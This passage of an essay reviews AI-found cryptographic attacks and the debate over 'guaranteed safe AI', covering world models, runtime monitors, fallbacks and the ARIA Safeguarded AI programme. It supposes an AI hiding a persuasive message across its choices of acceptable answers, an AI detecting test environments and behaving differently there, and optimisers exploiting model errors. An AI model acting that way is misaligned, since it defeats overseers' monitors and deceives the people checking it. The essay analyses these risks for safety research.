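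In November 2026 Anthropic published results that weaken the premise for structured lattices. A panel of cryptographers, which had received the results two weeks earlier, assessed them in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is an attack for quantum computers whose running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. With base-2 logarithms, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 raises n^(log n) from 2^64 to 2^100, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^1024.

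These figures leave out the other factors in the running time, which are enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are already infeasible. The new attack's advantage also appears as n grows, but the standards fix n at 256 and gain security by adding components. CIRG therefore finds that the attack does not break the standards, but it expects improvements soon and leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed to attack the standards.

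Anthropic reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other results in the collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG counts these findings as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. A failed attack does not prove that a system is secure, but it is more informative when the attacker has just succeeded against a related problem. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

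NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, said on 3 December that it remains confident in them and urged organisations to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography. CIRG also advises against delay, because the new attack needs far more quantum computing than breaking the older systems still in use. Those older systems face other threats too. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

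An earlier case shows how quickly people can lose confidence in a hardness premise. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cuts key recovery for the smallest version from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, well within reach of ordinary computers, and for the next version from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still impractical. The AI model took about 60 hours to find the attack. The newsletter qtonicquantum notes that HAWK had been available for researchers to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers, who had known of the attack for weeks, withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement.

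Cryptographers can test a hardness premise more thoroughly than engineers can test a model of traffic or weather, because the premise is an exact mathematical statement that anyone can attack without access to the systems that depend on it. But if it fails, every system that relies on it becomes vulnerable at once. An attacker can also store encrypted messages today and read them once a better method of breaking the encryption exists. Signatures on payments are safer in this respect, since the bank can stop accepting the old scheme as soon as somebody finds a practical attack.

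CIRG recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. If the bank required two signatures on every payment order, one based on lattices and one on an unrelated problem, the agent would have to forge both. The guarantee would then hold as long as at least one of the two problems was hard to solve.

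## The dispute over guarantees for AI agents in the open world

A payment limit controls what an agent sends to the bank, but the agent's owner usually cares more about what the payment leads to. Proving anything about those effects requires a model of the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues want such models for AI systems in general, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. Their examples range from translating programs between languages to choosing geoengineering measures that would stabilise the climate. Critics, including some who work on formal methods, mostly accept the proofs about programs but doubt that anyone can prove similar things about laboratories, economies or people.

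### Provisions for a wrong world model

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically, by listing what a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whatever the person does. The tank's unknown inflow was modelled the same way, as any value between 0 and D.

This is useful only if the list can be fairly short. A delivery robot could assume that pedestrians may move in any direction, but no faster than a sprinter. It would often have to wait, but it could still make deliveries. No similar physical limit applies to how people may respond to a message from an AI agent. A list certain to include their response would include almost everything.

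To handle errors that appear during operation, the proposal also includes monitoring software that compares observations with the world model and disables the AI if they don't match. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In the self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The main proof might assume that other cars keep to their lanes, while the backup's proof assumes only that the brakes work. If another car swerved out of its lane, the backup's proof would still hold. The fallbacks in ModelPlex lack this protection because their proofs rely on the same model as the controller's.

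Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving the AI's plans for a limited time. When the time runs out, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved a new plan. One defender of the approach points out that the verifier may only have to check that the backup could still take over after the next step or two, rather than prove the whole plan safe. For the tank, this means the agent's next choice of flow must leave enough room for the drain to prevent an overflow.

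One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be a serious danger only if its complicated plans work reliably, and they argue that if the world is predictable enough for that, people can also build sufficiently accurate models of it. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

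Their other, stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can dispute them.

### Can a proof about symbols cover a machine?

In 2024 one critic raised several objections, the first being that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to the critic, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

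Defenders answer that a model can be true without being precise. People may be certain that a room will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict its exact temperature. Defenders also point to bridges, which engineers design with approximate models and generous margins. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

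Engineers have used approximate models to build very safe bridges, but this is a record of past performance, and those engineers wanted their bridges to stand. Another critic replied that somebody who wanted a bridge to collapse could easily design one that followed all the rules. A powerful AI might also produce an unsafe design that follows all the rules, deliberately or not.

A related problem is choosing how much detail to model. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. On a circuit diagram, a power source never fails, so proving from the diagram that the ship keeps its power would be trivial. A proof at the level of atoms would be impossible. Engineers have to choose a level in between, and that level may leave out the real threat.

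### Viruses, servers and brains

Some of the proposed applications seem far beyond present science. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit for any DNA sequence a customer orders. The critic objected that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

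One defender replied that the verifier could screen the virus without predicting an illness. It could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any combination might let the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which an over-approximation is allowed to do. The defender acknowledged that the check is beyond current capabilities. It also would not cover a poison or a crop disease.

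Another defender suggested a simpler method of letting the machine make only sequences on an approved list. The proof then has to show only that the machine makes nothing else, which requires no biology. Experts still have to decide what goes on the list, but they can leave out anything they don't understand.

Software raises a similar difficulty. One commentator asked how anyone could prove that a program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need the code of every server the program might contact. Defenders propose verifying the server instead, so that no request can break it. The recent proofs about 123 software libraries took this approach, but such proofs protect only verified software, and most servers are unverified.

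The critic also argued that nobody could collect enough data to start such a simulation. Scientists who mapped a millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data. But many proofs need very little data. The tank's proof, for example, uses the water level, not the position of each molecule. A defender gave the example of a weight on a spring. Its total energy stays constant, so one can prove without any simulation that its motion will always stay within a limit. This answers the objection wherever a constant quantity like this exists, but nobody has found one for the behaviour of a brain or a large neural network.

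### Help from AI, and proofs that travel

The critic expected AI to help find proofs but not to help model the physical world, at least until it was superintelligent. The forecast about proofs came true faster than most people expected, and AI now proves properties of software on a scale that no human team could match. The evidence on modelling is more mixed. In the benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI often misdescribed even software, which is much easier to model than a body or an economy.

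Another objection is that a valid proof may not apply to the particular machine in use. A laboratory that receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser still needs to know that the synthesiser on its bench is the one the proof describes. Defenders propose hardware that identifies itself with a secret key and erases the key if anybody tampers with it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, still lists this problem as open. Other organisations need good reason to believe that a proof describes the system in front of them, sometimes without seeing its confidential details.

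### What the defenders leave out

Another critic complained that advocates use closed, well-understood fields, which exclude ordinary language, to argue that guarantees are feasible, but talk about current and near-future AI in general when arguing that guarantees are important. A commentator who broadly agreed asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, which would mean building a model that covers every way people might respond.

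The defenders concede much of this. They say the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, but is not a promising way to build a safe chatbot. If an AI might manipulate its users, they would restrict what it can communicate. When a task has exactly one correct answer and the verifier rejects everything else, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit beyond what the task determines.

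The same calculation works for tasks with several acceptable answers. If there are k of them and the AI may also decline, its choice can carry up to log₂(k + 1) bits. For a delivery schedule with 1,000 acceptable versions, that is about 10 bits, barely enough for two letters of the alphabet. But a thousand such schedules can carry about 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters of text, which is enough for a persuasive message if the reader can decode it. The restriction also rules out most of the jobs people want AI agents to do, such as writing reports or negotiating.

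### Does monitoring concede that there is no guarantee?

The critic who had complained about the shifting arguments called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. On this view, the defenders' plans for monitors and backups show that they don't believe they have one.

The objection overlooks that the proof shows only that if the world follows the model, the system is safe. Someone can be certain of the proof and still doubt that the world follows the model, and a monitor tests whether it does. Nobody disputes the arithmetic in the tank's proof, for example, but the proof assumes that the controller runs on time, which is still worth checking.

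But the objection does succeed against anyone who claims that the system is safe without qualification. Some premise about the future always remains, even if it is only a deviation bound for the time until the next check. The overall risk of harm that the specification covers is at most

    P(premise fails) × P(monitor or fallback then fails)

If the premise fails in one deployment in a hundred, and the monitor and fallback prevent harm in nine of ten such cases, the risk of harm is one in a thousand. That may be a great improvement, but both probabilities come from experience and judgement, not from a proof. One supporter of the approach acknowledged that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer for one imperfect layer of protection among several.

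### A reactor and a government

A monitor and a fallback can protect people from a wrong model only if four requirements hold. Instruments must be able to measure the variables that matter. There must be a known bound on how far the world can depart from the model between checks. The fallback must be safe even when the model is wrong. The checks and the fallback together must take less time than the harm takes to occur. The table applies these requirements to an agent that runs a chemical reactor and one that advises a government on economic policy.

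| Requirement | Reactor | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable variables | temperature, pressure and flow | prices and jobs, after a delay; public trust only roughly |
| Deviation bound | follows from the heat the reaction can release | none known |
| Safe fallback | stop the feed and cool | silence, or the old policy; either may do harm |
| Fast enough checks | seconds, against minutes | months, against days in a crisis |

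The reactor's requirements depend on one another. Suppose a reaction produces 40 kilowatts of heat at 140 °C, doubling with every 10-degree rise, and the cooling system removes at most 100 kilowatts. Above about 153 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, so the fallback no longer works. If the temperature can rise by at most half a degree per second, and it takes ten seconds to detect a problem and start the cooling, the fallback must begin at 148 °C or below. If the delay were a minute, it would have to begin at 123 °C or below, where this reaction may be too slow to be useful.

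All these figures are for one known reaction. An agent in an automated laboratory may also choose what to mix, and a bound measured on old mixtures may not hold for a new one. The laboratory could limit the quantity instead. If no mixture of the available ingredients can release more than 5 kilojoules per gram, one gram in a litre of water can raise the temperature by only about 1.2 degrees. This bound requires no model of the reaction. But it covers only heat, and a gram of the wrong mixture may give off a poisonous gas, which a thermometer would not detect.

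The bound is the first problem for the government's adviser, because an economy can change suddenly when people panic, and the advice can cause the panic. If a minister follows a recommendation to announce support for the banks, depositors may conclude that the banks are in trouble and withdraw their money within days, long before the next unemployment figures are published. Withdrawing the announcement would probably make things worse.

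Saying nothing isn't safe either, because delay also does harm during a banking crisis. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which is a fairer standard when every option is risky. But checking it requires a model of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

A containment layer could still ensure that the adviser's reports go only to named officials and that the adviser can't move money or contact the press. The officials would have to judge whether the advice is any good.

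Agents that write software fall between these cases. While an agent works on a copy of a system, a monitor can read every file, the fallback is to restore the copy, and nothing outside the copy changes until somebody approves the result. Once the agent has sent an email or published a program that others install, restoring the files no longer undoes the effects, and the case is closer to the adviser's.

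### How an optimiser finds the model's errors

Engineers often estimate a deviation bound by observing a system in ordinary operation. An agent that plans can make such a bound useless, because it compares many plans and chooses the one that looks best in its model. A plan may look best because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. The model's error is therefore likely to be larger for the chosen plan than for an average one.

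Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot trained mainly in the main corridor. The robot then finds a rarely used shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the training data contain none of the forklift traffic there.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that all plans are equally risky, and that the model's estimate of each plan's risk has an independent, normally distributed error. In ordinary operation, the model underestimates the risk by more than three standard deviations for only about one plan in 740, so engineers adopt this as their bound. The agent then picks whichever plan looks safest:

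| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan exceeds the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

This can happen even if the agent has no harmful goal. A better planner considers more plans, so the same bound becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more capable. In practice, the effect can be weaker or stronger because errors are not independent and plans differ in risk.

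An attacker can also look for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that assumes memory stores bits perfectly does not account for these flips.

Specifications have the same weakness. A measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

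The bound survives if it covers every plan the agent could choose, not just the usual ones. The one-gram limit gives such a bound, because no mixture can release more heat than its ingredients contain. For an agent that searches hard, it therefore matters more that the model never underestimates the danger than that its average error is small.

If no such bound is available, engineers can restrict the agent to plans similar to those they have tested. In the warehouse, a verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had data about it. Engineers can also measure the errors again with the new agent in control, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do in small steps. Remeasuring works only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI may detect features that occur only in the test environment.

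The environment can also adapt to an AI agent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A car that has covered a million miles without an accident probably has a low failure rate, but that record would no longer apply if drivers changed in this way.

### The state of research in 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", software that allows an action only after verifying that it is safe.

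The programme has since changed course. In November 2025, Dalrymple, then its director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had stopped looking for a team to develop specialised machine learning because commercial AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, the current director, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

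ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme puts cybersecurity first. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that researchers can verify today. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

This brings the programme closer to the view of its critics, who had always thought that proofs about software were feasible. The programme still covers the physical world, though, and its planned tools should be able to describe systems such as power grids, using probabilities where these are known and sets of possibilities where they are not. Ammann presents runtime monitoring as an additional layer of defence. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so part of the programme is developing ways to show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

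Delgrange proposes that agents learn their own world models in a form that a verifier can analyse. The agent would keep estimating how far its model departs from reality, and the verifier would use this estimate to limit how far ahead the agent may plan. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a change in the agent's behaviour or make the agent collect more data. In an unfamiliar environment, a language model would write a small program describing how the environment seems to work. A model checker would test the program, and the language model would correct it.

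Delgrange calls these "foundation world models" because agents could reuse them for many tasks. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange acknowledges serious obstacles. Existing estimates of model error often assume the data come from the same distribution, or that the agent has already explored every state. Repeated verification may also be too slow, and small errors in the generated models could grow with each revision.

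Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a world model needs more than good predictions before a safety engineer can rely on it. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but the engineer needs to know how a drop in visibility would affect a particular car, which is a causal question. Most current models also leave out the assumptions behind the safety argument, such as how far the cameras must be able to see. Zou proposes including them through what researchers at the University of York call structural causal world models. In fog, such a model should help to work out which safety claims no longer hold and what the car may still do.
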